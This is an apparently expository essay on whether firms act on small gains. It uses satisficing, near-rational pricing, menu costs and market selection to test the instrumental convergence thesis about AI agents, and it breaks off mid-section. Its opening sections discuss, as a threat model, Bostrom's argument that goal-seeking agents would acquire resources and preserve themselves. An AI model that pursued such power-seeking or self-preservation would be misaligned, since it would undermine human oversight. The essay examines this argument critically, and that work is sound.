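# Do Firms Act on Small Gains? Evidence from Economics and What It Suggests About AI Agents

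## Why look at firms, and what counts as a small gain

Economists and AI researchers both have reason to ask whether a capable goal-seeker will take an action that helps its goal only slightly. In the standard economic model, a firm chooses the most profitable of all its possible actions, so it would take any gain, however small, that exceeded the cost of getting it. AI researchers face the question when they try to predict how a machine with a goal will behave before anyone knows what the goal is.

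### From having a reason to acting on it

One basis for such predictions is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would have reason to pursue the same subgoals. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) lists five kinds of subgoal: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources. For example, more energy and more computers could help both a machine built to calculate digits of pi and one built to make paperclips.

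Bostrom first states that, across many different goals and circumstances, attaining these things "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized". From this he infers that they are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates the claim about what would help an agent, which he calls Goal Realization, from the claim about what the agent will do, which he calls Goal Pursuit. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An instrumental reason is a reason to do something because it helps achieve a further goal, and other reasons can outweigh it.

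In the bank example, the gain is large but a more important consideration outweighs it. An agent might also pass up a gain simply because it is small, and Bostrom's argument about resources is more vulnerable to this possibility. He expects that once self-reproducing space probes exist, gathering distant resources will take so little effort that it could be worthwhile even if their value were "somewhat marginal". A footnote describes an extreme case, an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can still use extra resources to check the count again and again. If the first check leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake, all later checks together can raise the chance of success by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Bostrom holds that an agent that maximizes expected utility (the value of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability) would still keep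 checking, and keep acquiring resources to do so, as long as no other action had a higher expected utility.

That conclusion holds only if the agent can get the extra resources without giving up anything relevant, and if it responds to even a slight difference in expected value. Bostrom addresses the first condition explicitly, noting that agents without easy ways to acquire or use resources may often find the investment not worth making, and that the same may hold for agents that compete with others of similar power. The second condition is an assumption about how agents choose. If capable goal-seekers act on small gains, we can predict that they will pursue a subgoal that helps only a little, unless something outweighs it. If they often let small gains pass, we can safely predict this only for subgoals that help a lot. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) raises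 a different doubt, warning that the thesis may be of little use for predicting the behavior of an agent whose final goals are unknown. Firms provide a long record of evidence on the second condition, because they have been choosing whether to take small gains for as long as economists have studied firms.

### What firms can and cannot show

Firms pursue profit, which accountants measure in money, and few other goal-seekers have a goal that can be measured this way. Firms also leave records of prices, costs and investments that outsiders can study for decades. They hire specialists to pursue profit, and *Behavioral Economics as Applied to Firms* (Armstrong and Huck, 2010) gives further reasons to expect better decisions from firms than from consumers. A company that sells to millions has more at stake in a choice than a shopper who buys the product a few times, and it makes the same choice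 often enough to learn from it. If it chooses badly, rivals may prosper at its expense, whereas consumers rarely leave the market because they shop poorly.

The chief weakness of the test is that a firm consists of many people. Richard Cyert and James March, who founded the behavioral study of firms in the 1960s, wrote that "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not". Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, uses this line as a starting point for studying what happens inside organizations. By his account, March described the firm as a political coalition whose executive brokers between members with conflicting aims. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, also write, "The firm is not an individual." They compare a firm's behavior to that of the wheat market, which people don't think of as a person with motives.

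An individual manager's aims are sometimes obvious. When American antitrust officials reviewed the merger of two companies researching a treatment for the same rare disease, they worried that a firm without a rival might take longer to find a treatment. They closed the case in 2004 and allowed the merger. Armstrong and Huck report that one factor in the decision was that the proposed chief executive had two children with the disease.

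Even people who agree on a goal may be unable to trace how their own work affects it. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Herbert Simon (1978) described studying Milwaukee's public playgrounds in 1934–35. Two agencies ran them together and argued continually over how to split the budget between maintenance and play supervision. Simon had learned from textbooks that they should move money toward whichever use returned more from the last dollar, until the two returns were equal. They could not, because nobody could measure what a dollar of either bought. The public works administrator saw a playground as a green place in a gray city, and the recreation administrator saw it as somewhere for children to play under adult guidance. These were public agencies, but Simon considered the pattern widespread everywhere. A company has the same trouble with a training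 course or a repainted lobby, because its accounts show total profit but seldom what each small action contributed.

Gibbons concludes that organizations can be both more and less rational than their members. Specialists and procedures make up for the limits of any one mind, while conflicts of interest waste some of what the members know. A firm may therefore miss a small gain because of internal politics, which would reveal little about goal-seekers in general. A firm that pursues small gains despite its politics is better evidence that strong goal-seeking extends to small margins. How far either finding applies to AI agents, which differ from firms in many ways, depends on what the findings are.

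### Five terms

Profit maximization means choosing the feasible action with the highest expected profit. Jensen and Meckling note that present value, today's worth of all future profits, is a more accurate measure, so a firm that gives up money this year for more later may still be maximizing.

Satisficing is Simon's word for searching until an option is good enough and then stopping. The aspiration level is the result that counts as good enough. It tends to rise when good options are plentiful and fall when they are scarce.

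Organizational slack is the resources an organization has beyond what it needs to keep running and keep its members. Cyert and March define it as the "disparity between the resources available to the organization and the payments" that hold its coalition together (quoted in Suzuki's study of slack and innovation).

X-inefficiency means getting less output from given inputs than is possible. It differs from using inputs in the wrong proportions or industries. The economist Harvey Leibenstein introduced the idea in *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"* (1966), observing that people and firms work less hard, and search for information less effectively, than they could. His dictionary entry *X-Efficiency* (2008) explains that he chose the letter X because no existing term seemed to cover everything that might be involved.

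Agency conflict occurs when what benefits an organization differs from what benefits the person deciding for it. Owners can reduce the conflict with incentives and monitoring, but both cost money, and Jensen and Meckling expect some loss to remain. Their paper opens with a passage from Adam Smith, who complained in 1776 that directors managing other people's money, like a rich man's stewards, excuse themselves from "attention to small matters".

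Long after Smith's complaint, *Theories of the Firm* (Machlup 1967) still listed three possible views of hired managers: that they give up some profit for other aims, that they seek profit more single-mindedly than a wealthy owner would, or that their training lets them make more profit than the owner could even while they pursue other aims.

Machlup also explained why the success of the profit-maximizing model in economics doesn't show whether firms act on small gains. Economists use the model to predict how a change in conditions will move prices and quantities across many firms, not what a particular firm will do. Machlup compared this to predicting that traffic will slow down in fog and on wet roads, which doesn't allow a prediction that a particular Mr. X will drive more slowly. Simon, who wanted to replace the model, argued that the market-wide facts usually cited in its favor would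 also hold if firms satisficed. For example, demand curves slope downward under many rules of choice. To learn whether firms act on small gains, economists have to look at the choices of particular firms.

### Small relative to what

A small gain is an improvement in the goal that is minor relative to the total at stake, so whether a gain counts as small can depend on which total is used. For example, a hypothetical shop with yearly revenue of $1,000,000 and profit of $20,000 would save $10,000 a year by changing its card-payment contract. The saving is small relative to revenue, at 1 percent, but equals half the shop's profit. For another shop with the same revenue but a profit of $200,000, the same saving would be 5 percent of profit.

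A gain can also be judged against its decision cost, which is the time, attention, money and disruption needed to find the gain and act on it. If comparing providers, negotiating and retraining the staff cost the first shop $9,000, the new contract is worth only $1,000 net in the first year. Over three years it brings in $30,000 against the same $9,000, so the length of time matters as much as the yearly figure.

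The sum can also look different to the manager who makes the decision. If her bonus is 1 percent of profit, she would receive about $100 a year from the new contract, and she would bear most of the trouble of switching.

### Four readings of an unexploited gain

Suppose the shop still has its old contract five years later. An outside observer calculates that the saving was available, which makes it an unexploited gain. There are four ways to interpret the shop's inaction.

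The saving may not have been worth its decision cost. Perhaps the owner spent those years opening a second branch, and a month of her attention was worth more there than the saving. Keeping the old contract would then have been the best choice for the shop. Of the four readings, only this one fits a firm that exactly maximizes its net gain.

Perhaps nobody at the shop knew that a cheaper contract existed. This explanation overlaps with decision cost, because looking for savings also takes time, and a shop with good reason to expect no savings was right not to search. The economist George Stigler modeled buyers as searching until one more inquiry would cost as much as they could expect it to save. Simon objected that a person would have to estimate the returns to searching in a situation already too complex to calculate. Ignorance is a separate explanation when a search would have repaid its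 cost and nobody made one.

The manager may have stood to lose from the change. For $100 a year, they would have had to give up several weekends and take the blame if the new machines broke down. This explanation doesn't require anyone to be careless or confused. Jensen and Meckling assume that every individual maximizes, and they still find that a manager who owns only part of a firm will run it in a way that makes it worth less than it could be.

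The owner may also have hoped to clear $20,000, done so, and stopped looking because results were already good enough. Leibenstein suspected that something similar explained why few firms hired consultants, even though the advice often paid for itself many times over.

The four shops look the same from outside, but they would respond to different changes. A leaflet about the cheaper tariff might be enough for the shop that didn't know about it, but wouldn't sway the manager with the $100 bonus until the owner changed her pay. The satisficing shop would probably start looking after a bad year. The shop held back by decision cost would switch once switching became easier or the saving larger.

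Decision cost is also the easiest of the four to abuse, because an economist who never measures it can explain any unexploited gain by supposing that the cost was high enough. Nothing a firm did could then count as evidence against maximization. Jensen and Meckling read satisficing itself as maximization subject to the costs of information and of deciding, and Simon allowed that the two might amount to the same thing in the long run if aspiration levels adjusted. Reading satisficing this way is convincing only if someone has estimated the cost from evidence other than the firm's failure to act.

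The observer may also have miscalculated, so that there was no gain to explain. The cheaper machines might fail on busy Saturdays, which the shop's staff would know but a visiting economist would not. Costs are especially hard to check. Armstrong and Huck point out that outsiders can rarely see a firm's marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, and that many studies infer it from the firm's prices by assuming that the firm maximizes profit. Such a study cannot find a pricing mistake, because any price the firm charges implies a cost at which that price maximizes profit.

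## What maximizing, near-maximizing and satisficing firms do with small gains

Even an observer who knew a firm's costs exactly would often find that a moderate pricing mistake cost the firm very little. This follows from arithmetic, and it limits what economists can infer when a firm passes up a small gain, because a firm that maximizes profit, one that nearly does and one that settles for "good enough" may all charge the same slightly wrong price.

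### Why small errors cost so little

A hypothetical firm has no costs and sells 100 − P units at a price of P. Its profit is P(100 − P), which is highest at a price of 50, where it sells 50 units and earns 2,500.

| Price | Profit | Share of the best profit lost | Gain from cutting the price by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2,400 | 4 percent | 19 |
| 55 | 2,475 | 1 percent | 9 |
| 51 | 2,499 | 0.04 percent | 1 |
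| 50 | 2,500 | none | none |

A price 10 percent too high costs the firm 1 percent of its profit, and a price 20 percent too high costs 4 percent. Prices too low by the same amounts reduce profit equally. If the price is 50 + d, where d is the error, profit is (50 + d)(50 − d), which equals 2,500 − d². The loss is the square of the error, so halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter. Economists call this a second-order loss.

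The gain from each further improvement also shrinks as the firm approaches the best price, 50. At a price of 60, the firm sells 40 units. If it cuts the price by 1, it gives up 1 on each of those units but sells one more for 59, so it gains 19. At 51, the same cut gives up 49 and brings in 50, so the firm gains only 1.

The same reasoning applies to any choice for which profit rises and falls smoothly around a peak, because the slope at the peak is zero. In *Demand Disturbances and Aggregate Fluctuations*, Jones and Stock (1987) derive the loss for a firm that hires the wrong amount of labor. The loss equals half the square of the hiring error times the rate at which the value of an extra worker's output falls as the firm hires more.

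The top of the profit curve looks less flat when a firm's margin is thin. Suppose that each unit in the example cost 80 to make. The best price would be 90, at which the firm would sell 10 units and earn 100. A price 10 percent off, either 81 or 99, would leave a profit of only 19, because the error of 9 is nearly as large as the margin of 10 between price and cost. When demand follows a straight line, as it does here, the share of profit lost is the square of the ratio of the error to the best margin. A grocer with thin margins therefore has much more reason to correct a small pricing error than a software company whose extra copies cost almost nothing.

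### Small losses to the firm, large effects on everyone else

George Akerlof and Janet Yellen built a theory of recessions on second-order losses in two papers published in 1985. Firms in the theory start out charging the best price. A small change across the economy, such as in the amount of money in circulation, then moves the best price. A firm that keeps its old price loses an amount that depends on the square of the change, so the loss is much smaller than the change. Akerlof and Yellen called this behavior near-rational, meaning that the firm doesn't maximize but would gain little by doing so.

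The firm's output changes far more than its profit. In the example, charging 55 instead of 50 reduces the firm's profit by 1 percent but its sales by 10 percent. If many firms did this at once, production and employment could fall sharply even though no firm lost much by leaving its price unchanged. In Akerlof and Yellen's model, only a fraction of firms had to behave this way. Akerlof and Yellen also assumed that firms had some power over prices and paid wages above the market rate to get better work. Jones and Stock got a similar result with competitive markets for both labor and goods, which showed that neither assumption was essential.

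In *Small Menu Costs and Large Business Cycles*, Mankiw (1985) reached a similar conclusion about firms that maximize exactly. In his model, a firm pays a "menu cost" whenever it changes a price, for example to print new catalogs and inform its salespeople. It changes the price only if the extra profit exceeds this cost. Suppose that spending falls across the economy, so that the firm's old price is now equivalent to 55 when 50 would be best. Cutting the price would add 25 to its profit, so if the menu cost is 30, the firm does better to keep the old price.

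Consumer surplus, the difference between what purchases are worth to buyers and what they pay, is 237.5 lower at a price of 55 than at 50. A price cut that costs the firm 30 would therefore benefit the firm and its customers by 262.5 in total, of which the firm would receive less than a tenth. Mankiw calculated the ratio of the total benefit to the firm's own benefit from a price cut after a 1 percent fall in demand. The ratio is 23 if a 1 percent price increase would reduce sales by about 10 percent, and over 200 if it would reduce sales by about 2 percent. Blanchard and Kiyotaki (1985) also found that small menu costs can have large effects on output and welfare in an economy of many firms that each have some power over their prices.

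In these models, a firm that holds its price through a deep recession passes up only a tiny gain. An observer might think the firm is ignoring a large gain, but most of that gain would go to other people.

### A band of acceptable prices

Mankiw's firm doesn't change what it is doing because changing costs money, whereas Akerlof and Yellen's firm doesn't because it isn't losing much. The two look alike when the firm makes a single choice, but *Almost-Maximization as a Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (Dixon, 2019) shows that they can behave very differently over time.

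Dixon's firm accepts any action whose payoff is within a small fixed amount, epsilon, of the best possible payoff. If the firm in the example accepts a loss of up to 25, it may charge anything from 45 to 55. If it accepts a loss of only 0.01 percent of its profit, it may still charge anything from 49.5 to 50.5, because the width of the price range is proportional to the square root of the permitted loss. If we know only that a firm comes very close to its maximum profit, we can therefore predict what it will do much less precisely than if we know that it maximizes.

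The band may be split into separate parts. Dixon describes two hills separated by a valley, one slightly taller than the other. A climber near the top of the lower hill is almost as high as anyone can get but far from the highest point. Similarly, a firm might do almost equally well as a cheap mass-market brand or as an expensive niche one. The gain from switching would be small, but the firm would have to change nearly everything to get it.

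A near-maximizing firm can choose any price in the band, and it can choose a different one each time. Dixon compares such a firm to an inexperienced archer, who aims at the center of the target and scatters arrows around it. If the firm's errors are unrelated to changes in the profit-maximizing price, they add to the variation those changes cause, and the firm's prices vary more than a perfect maximizer's would.

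The firm's price can even move in the wrong direction. Suppose the best price is 50 this month and 52 next month. A near-maximizer could charge 54 and then 49, cutting its price even though the best price rose. It would lose 16 in the first month and 9 in the second, a total of 25, which is within the limit.

To explain why prices don't change, Dixon also has to assume that the firm prefers simple plans and will choose an unchanging price if one is good enough. The firm uses this preference only to choose between plans that are already acceptable. In the two-month example, it could then hold any single price between about 47.6 and 54.4. A firm with a menu cost of 25 would hold its price at exactly 51, the best fixed price over the two months.

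Jones and Stock describe another near-rational firm, one that does adjust. When demand rises, it hires enough workers at the going wage to meet it, without checking whether the last worker's output is worth what that worker costs. The rule is easy to follow and costs the firm almost nothing, but it makes employment at these firms change more than it would if they maximized profit.

Dixon expects inertia where repeating an action takes no effort. A restaurant's prices stay the same until somebody changes them, and Coca-Cola charged 5 cents a bottle for over 60 years. A farmer can easily sow the same number of fields as last year, but he cannot repeat last year's harvest, which also depends on the weather.

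### Stopping at good enough

A near-maximizing firm chooses an action that does almost as well as the best one available, which limits the gains it can miss. A satisficing firm accepts any action that meets its aspiration level. Because that level may be far below the best the firm could do, it can miss large gains as well as small ones.

Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), illustrated this with someone selling a house. The seller regards $15,000 as acceptable. Buyers make offers one at a time, and he must answer each before hearing the next. He takes the first offer of $15,000 or more, and never finds out whether the next buyer would have paid $15,200 or $25,000.

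Simon also worked out the lowest price a maximizing seller should accept each day. It is the price the seller could expect to get eventually if he turned down that day's offers and set the best possible minimum on every later day. To calculate it, the seller would need to know the probability of every possible offer on every future day. Simon thought a real seller would start with a high price in mind and adjust it in response to the offers he received.

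Simon used chess to measure how much work a satisficer avoids. In the middle of a game, the next eight moves by each player can be played in about 10²⁴ legal sequences. By looking for a clearly good move rather than the best one, he had to examine fewer than 100 sequences in two test positions. A player who finds a forced checkmate doesn't need a better move, but a firm that finds an acceptable supplier might still save money with another and would have to keep searching to find out.

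If the search fails, Simon's decision-maker can look for more options instead of lowering the aspiration level, and a more persistent decision-maker does more of this. Easy successes can narrow the search.

In his Nobel lecture, Simon said that a firm can also satisfice by finding the best solution to a simplified problem. He and three colleagues did this for a company that wanted to keep its output and workforce steady but had to hold costly stocks of goods to do so. They assumed that every relevant cost rose with the square of a deviation, which made the best plan easy to compute. A firm using such a method may pursue tiny savings inside its model while overlooking bigger ones that the model leaves out. Better methods can change which gains a firm finds. Simon reported some agreement that formal rules for when and how much to reorder had significantly reduced the average inventories of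 American firms.

Dixon describes a case from his earlier work in which satisficing firms ignore a large gain and end up richer. Firms operate in pairs, and each one either cooperates with its partner or competes. Each earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both compete. If only one competes, it earns 3 and the other earns nothing. A firm keeps its strategy if it earns at least the average for the whole economy, and otherwise it probably switches. Two cooperating firms always meet this standard, so neither tries competing, although it would immediately earn 50 percent more. In every other kind of pair, at least one firm earns too little and is likely to switch. In the long run, all the pairs cooperate.

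### How good and bad years change the search

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Cyert and March extended satisficing from individuals to companies. In their theory, a company has several targets, such as sales, market share and profit, and sets them based on its earlier targets, its recent results and the results of similar companies.

In a good year, the company has enough orders to earn $1.3 million. It is going to meet its target, so nobody looks hard for savings. Managers hire extra staff, rent a nicer office and give larger pay rises than it takes to keep people. This spending is organizational slack, and it brings profit down to $1.1 million. A dispatcher works out new van routes that would save $5,000 a year, but nobody follows up. Because the company beat its target, it raises the target to $1.05 million.

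The next year orders fall, and the company is heading for a profit of $900,000. The shortfall starts a search, which Cyert and March called problemistic search because a problem sets it off. Managers first look close to the symptom and to what the company already does. What they find also depends on their jobs. In a 1958 study that Simon recounts in his lecture, he and DeWitt Dearborn compared executives' diagnoses of a troubled company in a business-school case. Sales and accounting executives saw a sales problem, while manufacturing executives saw a problem with internal organization.

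If the obvious remedies don't close the gap, managers search more widely and cut slack. They leave vacancies unfilled, give up the new office and adopt the dispatcher's van routes. Once profit recovers to $1 million and the target has gradually fallen to that level, they stop searching, even if other savings remain.

The van routes would have saved the same amount in the good year, when the company ignored them. Slack also made profit steadier by absorbing money in the good year and releasing it in the bad one. Simon describes it as a buffer between a firm's surroundings and its decisions, so an outsider can't predict the firm's response from market conditions alone. He notes that several theories of this type also assume that firms learn. These firms would approach maximum profit if conditions stayed the same for long enough, but the theories generally assume that conditions will change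 first.

Although slack can delay improvements, it can also fund experiments that managers couldn't justify in a bad year. A prosperous company may therefore make some improvements that a struggling one can't afford.

### Telling the firms apart

The models give different answers about when a firm will take a small gain.

| Type of firm | When it takes a small gain | What would count against the model |
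|---|---|---|
| Maximizer with no decision cost | Always | The firm leaves any real gain untaken |
| Maximizer with a decision cost | When the gain, added up over time, exceeds the cost | The firm ignores a gain well above a cost that someone has measured separately |
| Near-maximizer | Unpredictably, if its current action is already in the acceptable band | The firm stays outside the band |
| Near-maximizer that prefers simplicity | Only when its current action is no longer in the band | The firm keeps making adjustments inside the band |
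| Satisficer of Cyert and March's kind | Mainly when its results are below its aspiration level | The firm searches for gains equally hard in good and bad years |

The most informative test would vary the size of the gain and the firm's performance separately. Suppose two similar companies can each save $5,000, but only one has missed its profit target. If both face the same decision cost, a maximizer would make the same choice in either position, while a satisficer would be more likely to act after missing the target. If researchers offered increasingly large savings to companies that were meeting their targets, maximizers would accept once the saving exceeded the decision cost, but satisficers might keep ignoring even large savings. Surveys and company records provide some tests of this kind.

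Bad years complicate the comparison because they can also change decision costs. When orders fall, managers and machines have time to spare, so a maximizer might sensibly postpone small improvements until then. To tell whether a missed target or idle time alone prompted the search, a researcher could compare companies that narrowly missed their targets with those that narrowly met them, since both should have about the same amount of idle time.

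The new price a firm chooses is also informative. Suppose demand in the original example rises enough to move the best price from 50 to 65. A firm that stayed at 50 would lose 225, so both a near-maximizer with a tolerance of 25 and a maximizer with a menu cost of 25 would change their prices. The maximizer would go to 65, whereas the near-maximizer could stop anywhere from 60 to 70. Dixon suggests using this difference to tell them apart in data or experiments. To do this, an economist would have to know the best price quite precisely, which requires knowing the firm's costs.

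Company size might also help distinguish a near-maximizer's tolerance from a decision cost. If the tolerance is a fixed share of profit, a large company will pass up savings that a small one would take, even when the savings are equally easy to get. A decision cost need not rise with profit, since changing one supplier may take about as many hours at a company that earns $100 million as at one that earns $1 million.

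Some patterns fit more than one model. There is substantial evidence that firms become less likely to change a price the longer they have kept it, at least for a while. If a firm reviews its prices at regular intervals, a wrong price does more damage just after a review than just before the next one. Dixon shows that both a maximizer with a menu cost and a near-maximizer that prefers simplicity would therefore tolerate larger pricing errors as the next review approaches.

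### Where the flat top disappears

Losses are second-order only when a firm is choosing a level, such as a price, that can be too high or too low. Many opportunities require only a yes or a no. The shop with the expensive card-payment contract either switches or doesn't, and each year of delay costs it the full $10,000. Similarly, a company that pays 2 percent too much for identical supplies loses the whole 2 percent, because paying less for the same thing never begins to hurt it. The flat top of the profit curve can make a slightly wrong price nearly harmless, but it doesn't reduce the loss from this kind of waste, which Leibenstein called X-inefficiency.

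The rule also fails in close contests. Dixon gives the example of an Olympic final, in which a tiny error can turn gold into bronze. In business, if the lowest bid wins a contract and a rival has bid $100,000, a firm that lowers its bid from $100,001 to $99,999 goes from earning nothing to winning the contract. If the firm doesn't know the rival's bid, however, its expected profit may change smoothly with its own bid instead of jumping. Adding a dollar to the bid slightly reduces the chance of winning and slightly increases what the firm would earn if it won, so a small change near the best bid may barely affect expected profit.

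A small loss can be worth correcting if it recurs. If the firm charging 55 instead of 50 loses 25 every week, it loses 1,300 in a year. It should pay a menu cost of 100 to change the price unless it will review the price within four weeks anyway. Nath and Stretcher (2005) raise this point against Mankiw's argument in *Small Menu Costs and Large Business Cycles*, which extends the model in his paper of the same title to several periods. In their version, menu costs may have to be "relatively large" to stop firms from changing their prices after a shift in demand that they believe is permanent.

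A price that never changes can also get further and further from the best price. If the best price rises by 1 each month and the firm's price stays the same, the firm loses 1 in the first month, 4 in the second and 100 in the tenth. Over the ten months it loses 385, more than a quarter of it in the last month. A firm can therefore safely ignore these monthly changes for a while, but not indefinitely.

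Errors can also add up across decisions. A retailer that misprices each of its 1,000 products by 10 percent, with the same zero-cost demand curve as in the example, still loses only 1 percent of its total profit. But if one piece of software could correct all the prices, the retailer should compare its cost with the total loss on all 1,000 products. The software may be worth buying even though the gain from correcting any one price would not justify it. The loss becomes a larger share of profit when separate mistakes reduce the same total. If nine decisions, including pricing, staffing and advertising, each cost a company 1 percent of the remaining profit, it would lose almost 9 percent altogether.

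## Whether competition removes firms that miss small gains

A firm that loses 9 percent of its profit to small mistakes may still earn enough to stay in business, at least until it faces a rival that makes fewer of them. Many economists have used this kind of competition to justify treating firms as profit maximizers. They argue that more profitable firms grow while less profitable ones shrink or close, a process called market selection. Eventually, on this view, only firms that maximize profit remain, whether or not anyone at those firms intends to maximize it. If these economists are right, few firms can ignore small gains for long.

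### From better than rivals to best possible

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, tried to explain business behavior without assuming that anyone maximizes profit. He argued that when the future is uncertain, each action has a range of possible outcomes, so a manager can't pick the most profitable action in advance. The market still sorts firms by their results. He wrote that "realized positive profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability," and compared this to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everyone loafs.

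This kind of sorting doesn't require foresight. Alchian imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random, when only one road has gas stations. Before long, the only people still driving are on that road, and an observer might credit them with good judgment. He also borrowed the mathematician Émile Borel's example of two million Parisians who pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing, and if players leave the game to their heirs, a dozen or so pairs will still be playing after a thousand years. A company's long survival is therefore weak evidence that it makes good decisions, unless we know how many similar companies started with it.

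On Alchian's account, missing a small gain affects a firm's survival only if a competitor takes that gain. If every shop in a town overpays for card processing by $10,000 a year, the overpayment doesn't put any of them at a disadvantage to the others.

Milton Friedman made a stronger claim in a 1953 essay, which *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) quotes. He wrote that a firm will prosper and expand if its decisions match those of a well-informed maximizer, whatever its reasons for making them. If they don't match, the firm will tend to lose resources, and only "the addition of resources from outside" can keep it going. Friedman concluded that economists could assume firms maximize returns because that assumption roughly describes what firms must do to survive. But a firm that misses a small gain and still makes a profit isn't losing resources. It only grows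 more slowly than it could, unless its rivals' growth pushes prices down so far that it starts losing money.

In 1951, Stephen Enke limited the claim to industries with active competition. He expected surviving firms in those industries to have optimized "almost or completely", so Dixon's near-maximizers could survive there.

Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, asked when selection would produce the behavior of profit-maximizing firms. He argued that if maximizers earn the most and reinvest their profits in expansion, they will grow fastest and come to dominate the market. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) summarizes a later model by Nelson and Winter in which prices are fixed and all firms have access to the same technology, so one way of running a firm is always the most profitable.

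The argument that competition removes firms that miss small gains depends on four conditions. At least one firm must already be maximizing profit, because selection can only spread behavior that exists. Profitable firms must use their profits to grow. Each firm must make decisions in the same way for long enough that its growth reflects its methods and not one lucky year. The best method must also remain the best as the market changes, and Nelson and Winter themselves warned that it might not.

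### When firms grow only from their own earnings

Blume and Easley tested the argument in a model of a whole economy, in which prices respond to what firms produce. Each firm has one owner, who decides every period how much of the firm's revenue to spend and how much to reinvest. Firms must pay for their inputs before they have anything to sell, and they can't borrow, so last period's earnings limit this period's production.

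Blume and Easley proved that under these conditions a maximizer drives out a less profitable firm if their owners are equally patient and the maximizer's return on investment is persistently higher. The less profitable firm's share of all capital shrinks toward zero. This holds even if the two firms are in different industries or use different technologies.

If owners differ in patience, a worse-run firm can outgrow a better-run one. Suppose one owner turns every $100 of capital into $110 each year and reinvests 94 percent of it, or $103.40. A more patient owner misses some gains and turns $100 into only $108, but reinvests 97 percent of it, or $104.76. The second firm grows about 1.3 percent a year relative to the first and will eventually become much larger.

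Selection also cannot remove the only producer of something people need. As the firm's output fell toward zero, the price of its product and its return on investment would rise without limit.

Price changes can also prevent any firm from consistently earning a higher return than the others. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, four firms turn the same input into different mixes of two goods, x and y.

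| Firm | x per unit of input | y per unit of input | x multiplied by y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.135 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 |

An efficient economy would use only firms 1 and 2. For example, putting 30 percent of a unit of input into firm 1 and 70 percent into firm 2 would yield 0.335 units of x and 0.73 units of y, more of both goods than firm 4 can make from one unit. However, if consumers strongly want the two goods together, a glut of x makes its price collapse. Firm 1 then loses much of its capital, too little x reaches the market the next period, and the price rises again. When these price swings are large enough, firms 3 and 4 drive out firms 1 and 2.

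The last column of the table helps to explain why. In the most extreme case, only x would be worth anything in one period and only y in the next. Each firm's capital would then grow over the two periods in proportion to its x output times its y output, and firm 4 would do best because it makes a reasonable amount of both. In Blume and Easley's simulations, an entrepreneur who brought firm 1's better technology into a market of firms 3 and 4 could start with a third of all the capital and still lose it. But if firms 1 and 2 merged, they could divide their capital sensibly and would drive out the other two.

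### When investors can keep a firm going

As Friedman's phrase about resources from outside suggests, a firm can also survive by raising money from investors. If all investors forecast returns correctly, they will never fund a firm that doesn't maximize profits. Blume and Easley think this gives the selection argument little real support, because investors have already ruled out such firms at the start, leaving none for competition to remove.

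If some investors are mistaken, a firm's survival depends on whether its investors keep their wealth. In one example with two investors, the first expects the prices that would hold if everyone forecast correctly. The second always puts 87.5 percent of their money into an efficient firm and the rest into a wasteful one, which makes only 80 percent as much as another efficient firm from the same inputs. The first investor ends up with all the wealth only if they start with more than about 99.94 percent of it. Otherwise, the first investor puts too little money into the efficient firm that the second favors. That firm's product becomes scarce, its return rises, and the second investor earns enough from it to keep funding the wasteful firm.

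This outcome depends on the first investor's particular rule for dividing their money, and Blume and Easley note that similar rules can lead to an efficient outcome from any starting point. An investor who forecast correctly whatever everyone else did could also outgrow those who back badly run firms. But that investor would have to anticipate other people's mistakes, which Blume and Easley think is too much to assume.

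Their later survey describes a large class of economies in which Friedman's intuition does hold for investors. If people can trade on every possible event and are equally patient, only those with correct beliefs keep their wealth in the long run. If some of these trades are impossible, optimists may push the price of an asset so high that better-informed people sensibly spend more now and save less. Blume and Easley show that these people can then lose out because they save too little.

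### How long selection takes

A theorem about the long run doesn't specify how many years the process takes. If two firms start with equal capital and one firm's capital grows 1 percent a year faster, the ratio between them after t years is 1.01^t, which reaches 10 after about 231 years.

| Yearly growth in capital relative to a rival's | Years to a tenfold lead |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 24 |
| 1 percent | 231 |
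| 0.1 percent | about 2,300 |

These figures are for two firms that start out equal. A newcomer with 1 percent of the market's capital and a 1 percent advantage in yearly growth would need about 460 years to catch up with the other 99 percent.

A gain of 1 percent of profit has a much smaller effect on growth than a 1 percent advantage in the table. Suppose a firm earns 10 percent a year on its capital and reinvests all of it. If a rival finds a saving that raises its profit by 1 percent, the rival earns 10.1 percent, and its capital grows only about 0.09 percent a year faster. The rival would need roughly 2,500 years to build a tenfold lead. An error-free rival would still need nearly 300 years to build that lead over a firm that loses 9 percent of its profit to small mistakes.

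Luck can hide small differences between firms for a long time. Suppose the gap between two firms' annual growth rates varies randomly with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. After 25 years, a firm whose average growth rate is 1 percentage point higher would be ahead of its rival about 69 percent of the time. If the advantage were 0.1 percentage points, it would be ahead about 52 percent of the time.

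Selection works much faster when a small disadvantage causes a loss than when it only reduces a comfortable profit. Enke had in mind the first case, in which competition has pushed prices down to the costs of the best firms. Under those conditions, a company with $1 million in sales and costs 1 percent above its revenue loses $10,000 a year. With $50,000 in reserve and no new funding, it will last five years.

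### Why a profit maximizer eventually fails

Bad luck can slow selection down. When it can bankrupt a firm, selection may even work against firms that maximize profit, as Dutta and Radner (1999) showed in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*.

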